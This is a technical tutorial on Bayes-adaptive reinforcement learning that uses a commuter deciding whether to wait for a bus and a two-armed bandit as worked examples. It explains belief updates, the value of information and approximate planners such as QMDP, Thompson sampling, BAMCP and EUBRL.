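# Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning and approximate posteriors over unknown objectives

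## What are beliefs, rewards and policies?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with choosing a sequence of actions, where each action earns some reward and changes what is possible next. In Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, the agent (the program or person making the choices) does not know how its surroundings respond to actions or which outcomes carry reward, so it keeps a probability distribution over the possibilities. It updates this distribution as evidence comes in and takes future updates into account when planning, so it can work out how to explore before it has tried anything. Researchers have applied the same idea to a harder unknown, which is what a person wants a machine to do. In problems of realistic size, the exact distribution usually takes too much computation, so practical systems use an approximation, and errors in it can lead to errors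 in behaviour.

The vocabulary comes from statistics, control theory and operations research. A commuter at a bus stop is enough to introduce nearly all of it.

### Decisions over time

The commuter can wait or walk. Each time step lasts five minutes. If she waits, there is a 0.5 probability that a bus comes and gets her to work within the step. Otherwise, she is still at the stop. Walking takes three steps, and she cannot turn back. She gets a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else.

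This is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states (at the stop, a third of the way, two thirds of the way, at work) and actions. Its dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and its reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the expected immediate reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action alone, however she got there. The last ingredient is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The return is the discounted total:

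$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking always returns $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Waiting returns 1 if the bus comes in the first step, 0.9 if it comes in the second, and so on. The return is therefore a random variable, as *Bayesian Policy Gradient and Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Ghavamzadeh, Engel and Valko, 2016) points out, and the goal is to maximise its expected value.

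The discount factor $\gamma$ affects how waiting compares with walking. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next step counts, so waiting scores 0.5 and walking scores 0. At $\gamma = 1$ both score 1, because either gets her there eventually. Murphy (2024) makes the same point with a corridor of five cells in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview. He also interprets a discount of $\gamma$ as an assumption that the interaction ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$.

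A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from starting in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$. The best achievable value, $V^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. At the stop, waiting is worth $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times V^*(\text{stop})$ and walking is worth 0.81. If waiting is best, then $V^*(\text{stop}) = 0.5/0.55 \approx 0.909$, which is more than 0.81, so she should wait.

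Value iteration finds the values without guessing which action is best. It starts with a value of 0 everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. The stop's value goes 0.5, 0.725, 0.826, 0.872, approaching 0.909. For $\gamma$ below 1, each pass cuts the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times what it was. If the chance of a bus were 0.2 per step, waiting would be worth only 0.714 and she should walk. Waiting and walking are equally good when the chance is just under 0.3.

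### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Now suppose she does not know the chance of a bus. The company runs either a normal timetable, with a chance of 0.5 per step, or a reduced one, with a chance of 0.1. Before she reaches the stop, she gives the normal timetable a probability of 0.8, which is her prior.

One step passes without a bus. The likelihood is the probability of this evidence under each hypothesis: 0.5 if the timetable is normal and 0.9 if it is reduced. Bayes' rule combines the two, for a hypothesis $h$ and evidence $e$:

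$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The normal timetable gets $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$ and the reduced one gets $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. Dividing each by their sum, 0.58, gives her posterior, which is 0.69 for the normal timetable and 0.31 for the reduced one. Her belief is the distribution she currently holds, and this posterior becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence.

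| Steps without a bus | Probability of the normal timetable | Chance of a bus in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

The unknown can also be a number on a continuous scale. Murphy uses a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks among options ("arms", after slot machines) with unknown payouts, and its choices don't change the environment. If an arm pays either 0 or 1, a Beta distribution is a convenient way to represent a belief about its success rate. The distribution has two parameters. Each success adds one to the first, and each failure adds one to the second. The expected success rate is the first parameter divided by the sum of both. Beta(1,1) and Beta(2,2) both have an expected rate of one half, but a single success raises the first to two thirds and the second to three fifths. The second changes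 less because it started out more concentrated, so two beliefs with the same expected rate can differ in certainty.

### Chance and ignorance

The commuter's opening forecast of 0.42 reflects two kinds of uncertainty. Even if she knew the timetable, she could not tell whether a bus would come in the next five minutes. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance in the world. Her doubt about which timetable is running is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data and further observation could remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might put both at fifty-fifty, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

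Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the difference may not matter when an agent has to decide at once, and they note that Bayesians often use this argument in favour of plain probabilities. It does matter when the agent can postpone the decision or do something to learn more. Suppose the commuter has a neighbour who knows for certain that the chance of a bus is 0.42 in every step. Their forecasts for the next five minutes are the same. The neighbour should wait as long as it takes, since 0.42 is above the break-even chance and empty steps don't change his estimate. The commuter should give up after three empty steps, when her forecast has dropped to 0.26.

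The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data points that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly once the learner gets a second. Similarly, a live map of bus positions would let the commuter look up much of what seemed like chance at the stop. In machine learning, "epistemic uncertainty" usually has a narrower meaning. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter that compares physicists' usage with that of machine-learning researchers, uses the term for uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, which more training data would reduce. This meaning leaves out ignorance of possibilities that are not among the learner's hypotheses. If the drivers are on strike and no bus will come, the commuter cannot reach the truth however she divides her probability between 0.5 and 0.1.

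### When part of the state is hidden

The timetable affects what happens, but she cannot see it. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models such cases. The world has a state $w$ that evolves as in an MDP, but the agent receives only an observation $o$, drawn from a distribution $p(o \mid w)$. The hidden part of the state may stay fixed, as the timetable does for the morning, or it may change. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees a door through its camera. Many places in the maze could produce the same picture, and the best move may differ between them.

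A finite MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. In a POMDP, a policy that depends only on the current observation can do worse than one that uses the history. The stop looks the same to the commuter at the start and a quarter of an hour later. If she ignores how long she has stood there, she can always wait, for an expected return of 0.833 under her prior, or always walk, for 0.81. Tossing a weighted coin at every step to decide gives her at most about 0.84. An optimal policy is to wait up to three steps and then walk, for an expected return of 0.855. This policy has to use her history because the empty steps are her only evidence about the timetable.

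When the agent knows how the world generates its observations, the belief $b_t = p(w_t \mid h_t)$, the distribution over hidden states given the history $h_t$ of observations and actions, holds everything from the past that an optimal policy needs. In her case the belief is one number, the probability of the normal timetable, and the rule is to wait while it is above roughly one half. Making the belief part of the state turns the problem back into an MDP, called the Bayes-adaptive MDP when the hidden part is the unknown dynamics or reward. Murphy calls exact beliefs and policies for general POMDPs "wildly intractable". Designers therefore use substitutes, such as feeding the policy its last few observations or training a recurrent neural network whose internal memory comes to summarise the past.

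When facts are hidden, an agent also has to balance learning about them against earning reward, which is called the exploration–exploitation trade-off. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes a racing game whose track varies in slipperiness with the weather. Steering and braking work in much the same way on every track, but the agent must quickly learn how much grip the current one has. Testing the brakes early takes time but shows the agent how fast it can take the bends. The commuter's version of the trade-off is easy because waiting both gives her a chance of a bus and informs her about the timetable, while walking teaches her nothing about the buses.

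### Learning before deployment and during it

So far the commuter has known the relevant probabilities, but most agents have to learn them. In online reinforcement learning, the agent acts in the real environment with its current policy, uses the results to improve the policy, and repeats. Each such interaction during training or tuning is an online trial. Trials can be expensive, as in robotics, or dangerous, as in driving and medicine. Offline reinforcement learning avoids them, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as learning from previously collected data with no additional online data collection. Methods described by the older term "off-policy" can also learn from data that any policy produced, but they often go on collecting more. For this reason, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis,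 reserves "offline" for learning from a fixed dataset.

What an agent can learn offline depends on what the people or programs that generated the data did. An agent given a log of thousands of mornings on which every passenger waited for the bus can learn how often buses come, but nothing about how long the walk takes. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) states this formally. The data determine a model only for the state-action pairs they contain, and many models that differ outside those pairs fit the data equally well. This uncertainty is epistemic, and an agent limited to the log cannot reduce it.

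An agent trained offline can still reduce its uncertainty once it is deployed in the real environment, because "offline" restricts only training. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses "training" for updates to a policy's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. A policy that takes the history as its input can behave differently as evidence arrives without any change to its parameters. The commuter, for example, could work out her rule the night before, and what it told her to do would still depend on the buses in the morning. The paper also covers agents that search over imagined futures at deployment, agents that adjust their parameters temporarily, and agents that undergo extended fine-tuning, which is a return to online learning.

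A small experiment in the 2025 paper by Ni and colleagues shows that a policy trained without any online trials can still learn at deployment. They recorded data from only one arm of a two-armed bandit, which paid out half the time. They then fitted an ensemble, meaning several reward models trained separately on the same data. The models disagreed roughly ten times as much about the unseen arm as about the recorded one. A policy trained entirely inside these models tried the unseen arm at deployment before committing to either. This slightly reduced its return when the unseen arm was worse, but when that arm was better, the policy found it and stayed with it. A bandit is an easy test because its choices have no further consequences and model errors cannot accumulate over a sequence of steps.

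### Rewards the agent sees and objectives it must infer

In the standard MDP, the environment returns a reward after each action, so the agent can see how well it is doing. But a person had to write the reward function and may have left things out. In the commuter example, the reward depends on arrival but not on rain, so an optimal policy could leave her soaked. Murphy retells the story of an Indian town that paid a bounty for cobra heads and ended up with more cobras because people began to breed them.

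The principal is the person or group whose objective the agent should serve. The commuter is the principal for the route planner on her phone. After a journey, the planner receives no number that measures how well the journey suited her. Ni and colleagues (2026) allow for deployment without rewards by leaving rewards out of the history, and they note that an agent can still improve during deployment if its observations are informative. The planner's informative observations are what she types, which suggestions she rejects and how she travels.

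Bayes' rule still applies when the hypotheses are a person's possible objectives. The likelihood is then the probability that she would act as she did if she had a given objective. To compute it, the planner needs a model of how she makes choices, and its conclusion can depend on that model. Suppose she walked to work. If the planner assumes she knew the buses were running normally, the walk is evidence that she enjoys walking. But if the planner allows that she may have doubted the timetable, she could also have walked just to get to work early.

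The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building agents that are uncertain about their reward function. In Murphy's account, the agent treats this function as an unknown part of its environment, in a cooperative game between human and machine called an assistance game. If the agent is unsure whether the human would welcome an action, it has a reason to ask first.

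## How can an agent plan its exploration before acting?

An agent gives something up now when it asks a question or tries an unfamiliar action, and it benefits only if the result leads to a better decision later. To judge whether exploring is worthwhile, it has to predict what it might find out and what it would then do differently. The Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) makes these predictions part of an ordinary planning problem. Its solution specifies what to try first, when to stay with it and when to give up, and in principle the agent can compute all of this before its first action.

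### The belief as part of the state

The state of a BAMDP is the pair $(s,b)$ of the physical state, such as standing at the bus stop, and the current belief. It is often called a hyperstate. Let $\theta$ stand for one hypothesis about the dynamics and the reward, so that $b(\theta)$ is the probability the agent gives it. Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the case in which both dynamics and reward are uncertain. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and sees reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

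$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,P_\theta(s', r \mid s, a)$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the agent rescales the results so that they sum to 1. To predict what an action will do, it averages over the hypotheses, as the commuter did for her forecasts:

$$P_b(s', r \mid s,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,P_\theta(s', r \mid s,a), \qquad R_b(s,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,R_\theta(s,a)$$

The Bellman equation then becomes

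$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ R_b(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',\,r} P_b(s', r \mid s,a)\; V^*(s', b') \Big]$$

The important change from the equation for a known MDP is the $b'$ in the last term. Each possible result leads to its own updated belief, and the agent values its future assuming it will act as well as it can on that belief. A policy that picks a maximising action in every pair $(s,b)$ is Bayes-optimal, meaning no other policy has a higher expected return under the agent's prior. Like the commuter's rule for when to start walking, this policy is a fixed rule over hyperstates, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) points out.

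A belief over infinitely many hypotheses can still be compact. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual choice for a finite set of states, a Dirichlet distribution. It extends the counts of the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes, so the belief is a table with one count for each transition.

Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, credit the idea to Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba, who in 1959 paired the physical state with an "information pattern" summarising the past and applied dynamic programming to the pair. In control theory, Alexander Feldbaum studied the same problem in the early 1960s as "dual control", because a control signal both steers a system and reveals how it responds. J. J. Martin wrote a book on Bayesian decisions in Markov chains with uncertain transition probabilities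 in 1967. The name "Bayes-adaptive" comes from Duff's doctoral thesis, *Optimal learning* (2002), which treats learning itself as a sequential decision problem and looks for the behaviour with the highest expected reward over the agent's whole time in an uncertain world, including the time it spends learning.

### A known arm and an unknown one

Suppose an agent has a fixed number of pulls on a two-armed bandit, with no discounting. The known arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown arm gives 1 or 0, and the agent considers it equally likely to be a good arm, which gives 1 with probability 0.7, or a bad arm, which gives 1 with probability 0.2. The unknown arm's expected reward is therefore 0.45, slightly less than the known arm's.

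We can work backwards from the last pull. At that point the agent has no further use for information, so it should take the arm with the higher expected reward. That arm is the unknown one only if its probability of being good has risen above 0.6.

With two pulls left, trying the unknown arm gives an expected reward of 0.45. If the pull is rewarded, which has probability 0.45, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the arm is good to 0.35/0.45, or 0.78. The arm's expected reward is then 0.589, and the agent should pull it again. If the pull isn't rewarded, the probability that the arm is good drops to 0.27, and the agent should go back to the known arm. The expected total from trying the unknown arm first is $0.45 + 0.45 \times 0.589 + 0.55 \times 0.5 = 0.990$. Two pulls of the known arm give an expected total of 1.000, so the agent should not try the unknown arm.

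With three pulls left it should. Here "P(good)" is the agent's current probability that the unknown arm is good:

```
3 pulls left, P(good) = 0.50
|
|-- known arm:   0.5 + 1.000                        = 1.500
|
`-- unknown arm: 0.45 + 0.45 x 1.184 + 0.55 x 1.000 = 1.533  (best)
    |
    |-- pays (0.45): 2 pulls left, P(good) = 0.78
    |   |-- known arm:   0.5 + 0.589                          = 1.089
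    |   `-- unknown arm: 0.589 + 0.589 x 0.662 + 0.411 x 0.5  = 1.184  (best)
    |       |-- pays (0.589):  P(good) = 0.92, unknown arm pays 0.662
    |       `-- fails (0.411): P(good) = 0.57, known arm pays 0.500
    |
    `-- fails (0.55): 2 pulls left, P(good) = 0.27
        |-- known arm:   0.5 + 0.5    = 1.000  (best)
        `-- unknown arm: 0.336 + 0.5  = 0.836
```

The agent can build this tree without pulling either arm. The best plan is to pull the unknown arm until it first fails, then switch to the known arm.

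### Why exploration needs no bonus

The agent's first pull of the unknown arm lowers its immediate expected reward by 0.05. With two pulls left, a success raises the expected reward on the last pull from 0.5 to 0.589, so the expected benefit is $0.45 \times 0.089 = 0.040$. With three pulls left, the benefit is $0.45 \times (1.184 - 1.000) = 0.083$. These amounts are the value of information. The Bellman equation includes them without a separate reward for curiosity, because each branch of the tree continues from the updated belief. A failure adds nothing to them, since the agent then chooses the arm it would have chosen anyway.

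The expected value of information cannot be negative. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves this by noting that an agent can always ignore an observation and do what it would have done without it. However, the agent cannot expect an observation to raise its estimate of the arm. In the example, its probability that the arm is good rises to 0.78 with probability 0.45 and falls to 0.27 with probability 0.55, which averages to the 0.50 it started with.

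Information is more valuable when more pulls remain, so the agent tolerates more failures from the unknown arm. With four pulls left, trying the unknown arm first has an expected total reward of 2.083, against 2.033 for starting with the known one. If the unknown arm gives a reward on the first pull and fails on the second, its expected reward per pull is 0.484, below the known arm's 0.5. The agent should still try it again, because with two pulls left doing so has an expected total reward of 1.037, against 1.000 for switching to the known arm.

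Many practical methods plan without considering how the agent's beliefs will change, and instead add a bonus to the reward of unfamiliar actions. In the example, a bonus of more than 0.05 for the first pull of the unknown arm would make the agent correctly try it with three pulls left, but also wrongly try it with two left. The correct bonus depends on how much time remains and on everything else in the tree. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, observe that early behaviour is very sensitive to the exact bonus and that detailed prior knowledge is hard to express as a bonus. They compared a tree search that approximates Bayes-optimal planning with a planner that adds a bonus based on visit counts, using the best settings for each within a limit on planning time. In a maze, the tree search collected 965 units of reward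 on average and the bonus planner 185. In a simpler task with two loops, the tree search collected 388 and the bonus planner 386.

Bonuses are still attractive because they take little compute and some of them provably work in any environment of a given size. In *EUBRL*, Ma and Lee (2025) argue that a bonus added to an unreliable reward estimate can mislead the agent. Their method takes a weighted average of the estimated reward and a measure of epistemic uncertainty, with more weight on the uncertainty where the agent knows less. They prove that its total loss while learning grows at nearly the lowest possible rate in the worst case. Bayes-optimality is a different aim because it concerns average performance over a prior.

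### Planners with less foresight

Other planners keep the belief but simplify how it changes. The table lists their expected returns over three pulls in the two-arm example, under the same prior.

| Planner | First pull | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Unknown arm | 1.533 |
| Mean MDP | Known arm | 1.500 |
| QMDP | Known arm | 1.500 |
| Thompson sampling, with a new draw for every pull | Either, with equal probability | 1.469 |
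| An agent that already knows whether the arm is good | The better arm | 1.800 |

The mean MDP is the ordinary MDP that results from averaging the hypotheses and, as Ma and Lee put it, fixing the belief during planning. This replaces $b'$ with $b$ in the Bellman equation. The planner values every pull of the unknown arm at 0.45, so it takes the known arm. It may update its belief after each real step and plan again, but the known arm provides no evidence about the unknown one. Over a thousand pulls it would earn 500, even if the unknown arm would have paid 700. Duff and Barto trace this method to a 1965 technical report, which already described the flaw that if a very good policy looks bad at the outset, the agent may never collect the data that would correct its estimate.

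Thompson sampling does explore. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its belief, acts as if that hypothesis were true, and updates on what happens. In the example, it draws "good" half the time and then pulls the unknown arm. Over three pulls this is slightly worse than never experimenting, because the agent may still try the unknown arm on the last pull, when it can no longer use what it learns. Over a thousand pulls it does far better than planning with the mean MDP and averages only a few units less than the 600 that a fully informed agent would expect. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report a proof by Guha and Munagala that, for two-armed bandits, Thompson sampling chooses the worse arm at most twice as often in expectation as the best possible policy, for any number of pulls.

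Malcolm Strens extended Thompson sampling to MDPs in 2000. The agent samples a complete model, solves it, follows the resulting policy for an episode or a fixed number of steps, then samples again. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that such an agent cannot deliberately choose an action whose only use is to provide information. Suppose the commuter could look up which timetable is running before she goes to the stop. Knowing it would raise her expected return from 0.855 to 0.889, so looking it up is worthwhile if it lowers her return by less than 0.034. A Thompson sampler draws one timetable and plans as if it were certain, so it assigns no value to looking. Planning with the mean MDP doesn't either, because it assumes her belief won't change.

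QMDP has the same blind spot for a different reason. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced it as a cheap way of acting in POMDPs. Let $Q^*_\theta(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ and then acting optimally in a world where $\theta$ is known to hold. QMDP averages these values:

$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(s,b,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q^*_\theta(s,a)$$

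As *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) explains, this scores actions as if the agent could see the hidden state perfectly from the next step onwards. With three pulls left in the two-arm example, the unknown arm gets 0.45 for the first pull. The planner assumes that the agent will then know whether the unknown arm is good, so it counts the last two pulls as 1.4 if the arm is good and 1.0 if it is bad. These average 1.2, which brings the total to 1.65. The known arm gets $0.5 + 1.2 = 1.70$.

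The 1.2 appears in both totals because QMDP assumes that the agent will learn the truth whichever arm it pulls. Under that assumption, trying the other arm gives up 0.05 without gaining any extra information. Allowing more pulls doesn't change the choice, because they add the same amount to both totals. Pulling the known arm yields 0.5 and leaves the agent exactly as uncertain as before, so it makes the same calculation again and never tries the other arm.

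QMDP also overestimates how well the agent will do. Its estimate of 1.70 lies between the true optimum of 1.533 and the informed agent's 1.800. This fits a general result in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) that QMDP's value is an upper bound on the true value and at least as tight as the informed agent's. The overestimate can make waiting look too good. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) gives an example in which an agent has to guess a hidden state and no policy is worth more than 0.5. QMDP values waiting at $\gamma$, the discounted reward for a correct guess one step later, so an agent using it can choose to wait rather than guess, even though waiting brings no improvement.

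A QMDP agent may still take an action that happens to be informative. Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, describe the tiger problem, in which one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a large reward. The agent can listen for a small penalty, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. QMDP may choose to listen because opening a door at random is dangerous, but it would give the same score to pausing for the same penalty without hearing anything. Sutton and Barto say the method can still work surprisingly well. Its success is easiest to understand in problems where the agent's ordinary actions reveal the hidden facts anyway, as waiting for the bus does.

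*Hindsight is Only 50/50* gives a lower bound on the reward lost through such shortcuts. Suppose an action, such as looking up the timetable, yields observations but would never be taken by a fully informed agent. If the information is worth more than the reward given up to get it, planners that rely on solutions to the underlying MDP lose at least the difference.

An agent can also estimate the value of information directly. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a heuristic by Richard Dearden and co-authors that adds to each action's expected value the gain from learning exactly how good that action is. With two pulls left in the example, it scores the unknown arm at 1.200 and the known arm at 1.125, so the agent would experiment when it shouldn't. The heuristic treats one pull as enough to reveal how good the arm is, but even a good arm fails three times in ten.

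### What Bayes-optimality leaves open

The guarantee holds only on average over the prior. The three-pull plan earns an average of 1.938 if the unknown arm is good and 1.128 if it is bad. With equal odds, the overall average is 1.533, but an agent facing a bad arm would have done better using the known arm throughout. A good arm also fails on its first pull with probability 0.3, after which the agent abandons it and never learns that it was good. If the agent had started with a probability below about 0.46 that the arm was good, it would not have tried it. Guez and colleagues describe the policy as the best course of action for a Bayesian agent with respect to its prior, and note that an agent that knew the true model could expect to earn at least as much.

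An agent that has to do well in every environment may need to explore more than is optimal under its prior. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter study a learner that knows only that its environment belongs to a finite set. They combine the Bayes-optimal policy with a separate exploring policy and obtain worst-case bounds on how much experience the learner needs.

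Computation is the other obstacle. If every state can lead to every other, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count $|S|^t$ reachable hyperstates after $t$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of physical states. With ten states and twenty steps, that is $10^{20}$. Bellman called this the "problem of the expanding grid". Tracking counts instead of full histories reduces the number, since the order of events often doesn't matter. Duff and Barto's example of twenty flips divided between two biased coins has about a trillion possible complete histories but only 10,626 different sets of counts. Bandits with independent arms and discounted rewards can be solved more easily with the Gittins index. For each arm separately, the agent computes the highest rate of discounted reward it can get from that arm by choosing the best time to stop, then pulls the arm with the highest rate. This doesn't work in general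 when actions also change the physical state, so most planners search only part of the tree or learn an approximation to its values.

Irreversible actions cause trouble even for an agent with unlimited computing power. A Bayes-adaptive planner can account for failures to which its belief assigns some probability. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) presents a planning method for tasks that an agent can permanently fail. When a simulated future reaches a set of states that the agent cannot leave and where it can no longer complete the task, the search stops there and assigns a value of 0. The weight of such futures in the plan depends on the agent's belief.

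Suppose that a bad arm in the two-arm example also breaks the machine on its first pull, so that neither arm pays again. With equal odds and $n$ pulls left, trying the unknown arm is worth $0.35n + 0.1$. This is always less than the $0.5n$ from the known arm, so the Bayes-optimal agent never tries the unknown arm, however many pulls it has left. But if the agent starts out 90 per cent sure that the arm is good and has a hundred pulls left, it expects 63 from trying the arm and 50 from the known one, so it tries the arm at once. If the arm is bad, the agent gets 0.2 on average and then nothing more, so it can't use what it has learned. Designers can make an agent more cautious than its beliefs warrant, but it will then pass up some arms that are good.

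## How are belief-based policies approximated?

The full planning tree is usually too large to compute, so researchers approximate the Bayes-optimal policy, mostly in one of two ways. Search methods sample possible futures each time the agent has to act. Training methods have the agent practise in many simulated worlds in advance, until a neural network has learned how to explore. Choosing an action then takes only a quick pass through the network.

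### Searching with sampled models

Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP) is the tree search that Guez and colleagues compared with exploration bonuses. Before each real action, it repeats these steps until its planning time runs out:

1. Draw one model of the environment from the current belief.
2. Start from the current history and move down the tree of possible futures. After each history $h$, choose the action $a$ with the highest $Q(h,a) + c\sqrt{\log N(h)/N(h,a)}$, and draw the next state from the sampled model.
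3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the simulation with a simple default policy.
4. Update $Q(h,a)$ for every action taken on the way down, so that it equals the average return of the simulations that took $a$ after $h$.

The agent then takes the action with the highest $Q$, observes the result, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and searches again. $N$ counts how often the simulations have passed through a point in the tree, and the square-root term directs them towards actions they have rarely tried. This term resembles an exploration bonus, but it is not added to the reward, and the agent ignores it when choosing a real action.

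An exact planner would update the belief at every node of the tree, which takes a lot of computation for all but the simplest priors. BAMCP applies Bayes' rule only at the root. The two-arm example shows why this is enough. Suppose 1,000 simulations start by pulling the unknown arm, with about 500 using the good model and 500 the bad one. The arm succeeds in about 350 of the first group and 100 of the second, so 450 simulations reach the branch for a success. Of those, 350 use the good model, a fraction of 0.78, which matches the posterior from Bayes' rule. The same count for a failure gives 150 out of 550, or 0.27.

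The proof requires the search to choose actions within the tree based on the history, not on the sampled model. If simulations pulled the unknown arm only when they had drawn the good model, the search would value that arm at 0.7 per pull instead of 0.45. This requirement also distinguishes BAMCP from Thompson sampling, which acts on a single sampled model. BAMCP looks for the action that does best on average across all the models that could have produced a given history, so it can assign a value to information.

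BAMCP's value estimates converge to the Bayes-optimal values, to within a chosen precision, as the number of simulations grows. Guez and colleagues checked this on bandits, where the Gittins index gives the exact answer. Convergence was slow when two actions were almost equally good. In one such case, an unknown arm with a Beta(17,19) belief was worth 10.088 in discounted reward and a known arm 10.084, so choosing the wrong arm would have lowered the expected reward by only 0.004. They also note that BAMCP has no guarantee for a limited number of simulations, and that the search can take a long time to find a good plan in a part of the tree where rewards are generally low.

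Much of BAMCP's speed comes from "lazy" sampling, which draws only the parts of a model that a simulation visits. This made planning in the maze about 35 times faster. On a ten-by-ten grid with a single rewarding state, BAMCP collected 32.7 units of reward, compared with 21.8 for a method that merges several sampled models optimistically and 10.4 for an earlier tree search.

Guez and colleagues also tested BAMCP on an infinite grid in which each row and column had its own hidden tendency to contain rewards. BAMCP collected more reward with the correct prior than with one that swapped the row and column parameters. More search brings the agent closer to the best behaviour under its prior, but it cannot correct the prior.

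The original algorithm maintains a belief over only the dynamics and assumes that the agent knows the reward function, as *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) points out. Chen and colleagues extend the search to uncertain rewards and to models learned from a fixed dataset.

### Planning with a fixed belief

A cheaper approach keeps an exact belief but plans in the mean MDP, which on its own gives the agent no reason to explore. EUBRL, the method by Ma and Lee, supplies one by changing the reward:

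$$r_{\text{EUBRL}}(s,a) = \big(1 - P_U(s,a)\big)\, r_b(s,a) + P_U(s,a)\, \mathcal{E}_b(s,a)$$

Here $r_b$ is the expected reward under the belief and $\mathcal{E}_b$ measures epistemic uncertainty about the action's reward and next state. The weight $P_U$ is this uncertainty divided by its maximum value. The expected reward has no weight when uncertainty is at its maximum, and the two terms have equal weight when uncertainty has dropped to half of that. The agent solves the resulting MDP by value iteration, acts, updates its belief and solves the updated MDP.

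Ma and Lee ran 500 trials of 1,000 steps on two small standard problems. In Chain, the agent has to keep moving along a row of states, despite random slips, to reach a large reward. In Loop, it has to find the better of two circuits.

| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |
| Bonus based on visit counts (BEB) | 3,430 | 386 |
| Thompson sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| RMAX, which assumes the best about unfamiliar actions | 3,090 | 394 |
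| Mean MDP without a bonus | 3,078 | 233 |

The margins over the best alternatives are small. Another bonus method scored 3,465 on Chain, within the statistical error of EUBRL's result. EUBRL had a clearer advantage in larger problems with rare rewards. In a noisy version of DeepSea, a grid whose reward lies in the far corner, a variant with a more exploratory prior solved the task in all 20 runs at every size tested. Ma and Lee did not compare EUBRL with BAMCP, so the results don't show how much EUBRL loses by leaving future belief changes out of its plans.

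EUBRL can also fail if the prior is confidently wrong. Ma and Lee construct a two-armed bandit in which the prior favours the worse arm with little uncertainty. With high probability, the agent keeps choosing that arm indefinitely, because its reward for exploring depends on its estimate of its own uncertainty, which is too low.

### Training a memory on many worlds

The other family of methods relies on meta-learning, or learning how to learn. A designer writes a generator that produces worlds at random, such as mazes with different goals. In each round of training, the generator draws a world $M$ from a distribution $p(M)$ without telling the agent which one it is. The agent acts in this world for a while, and the training algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the average return over all worlds:

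$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,M}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

If the policy can use its whole history, this is the same objective as in a BAMDP with prior $p(M)$. A policy that maximises it is therefore Bayes-optimal, even if nobody has written down a belief or applied Bayes' rule. For example, if a generator produces the good and bad versions of the unknown arm equally often, the best rule over three pulls is still to switch to the known arm after the first failure. Training that reinforces behaviour that earns more on average can find this rule by trial and error.

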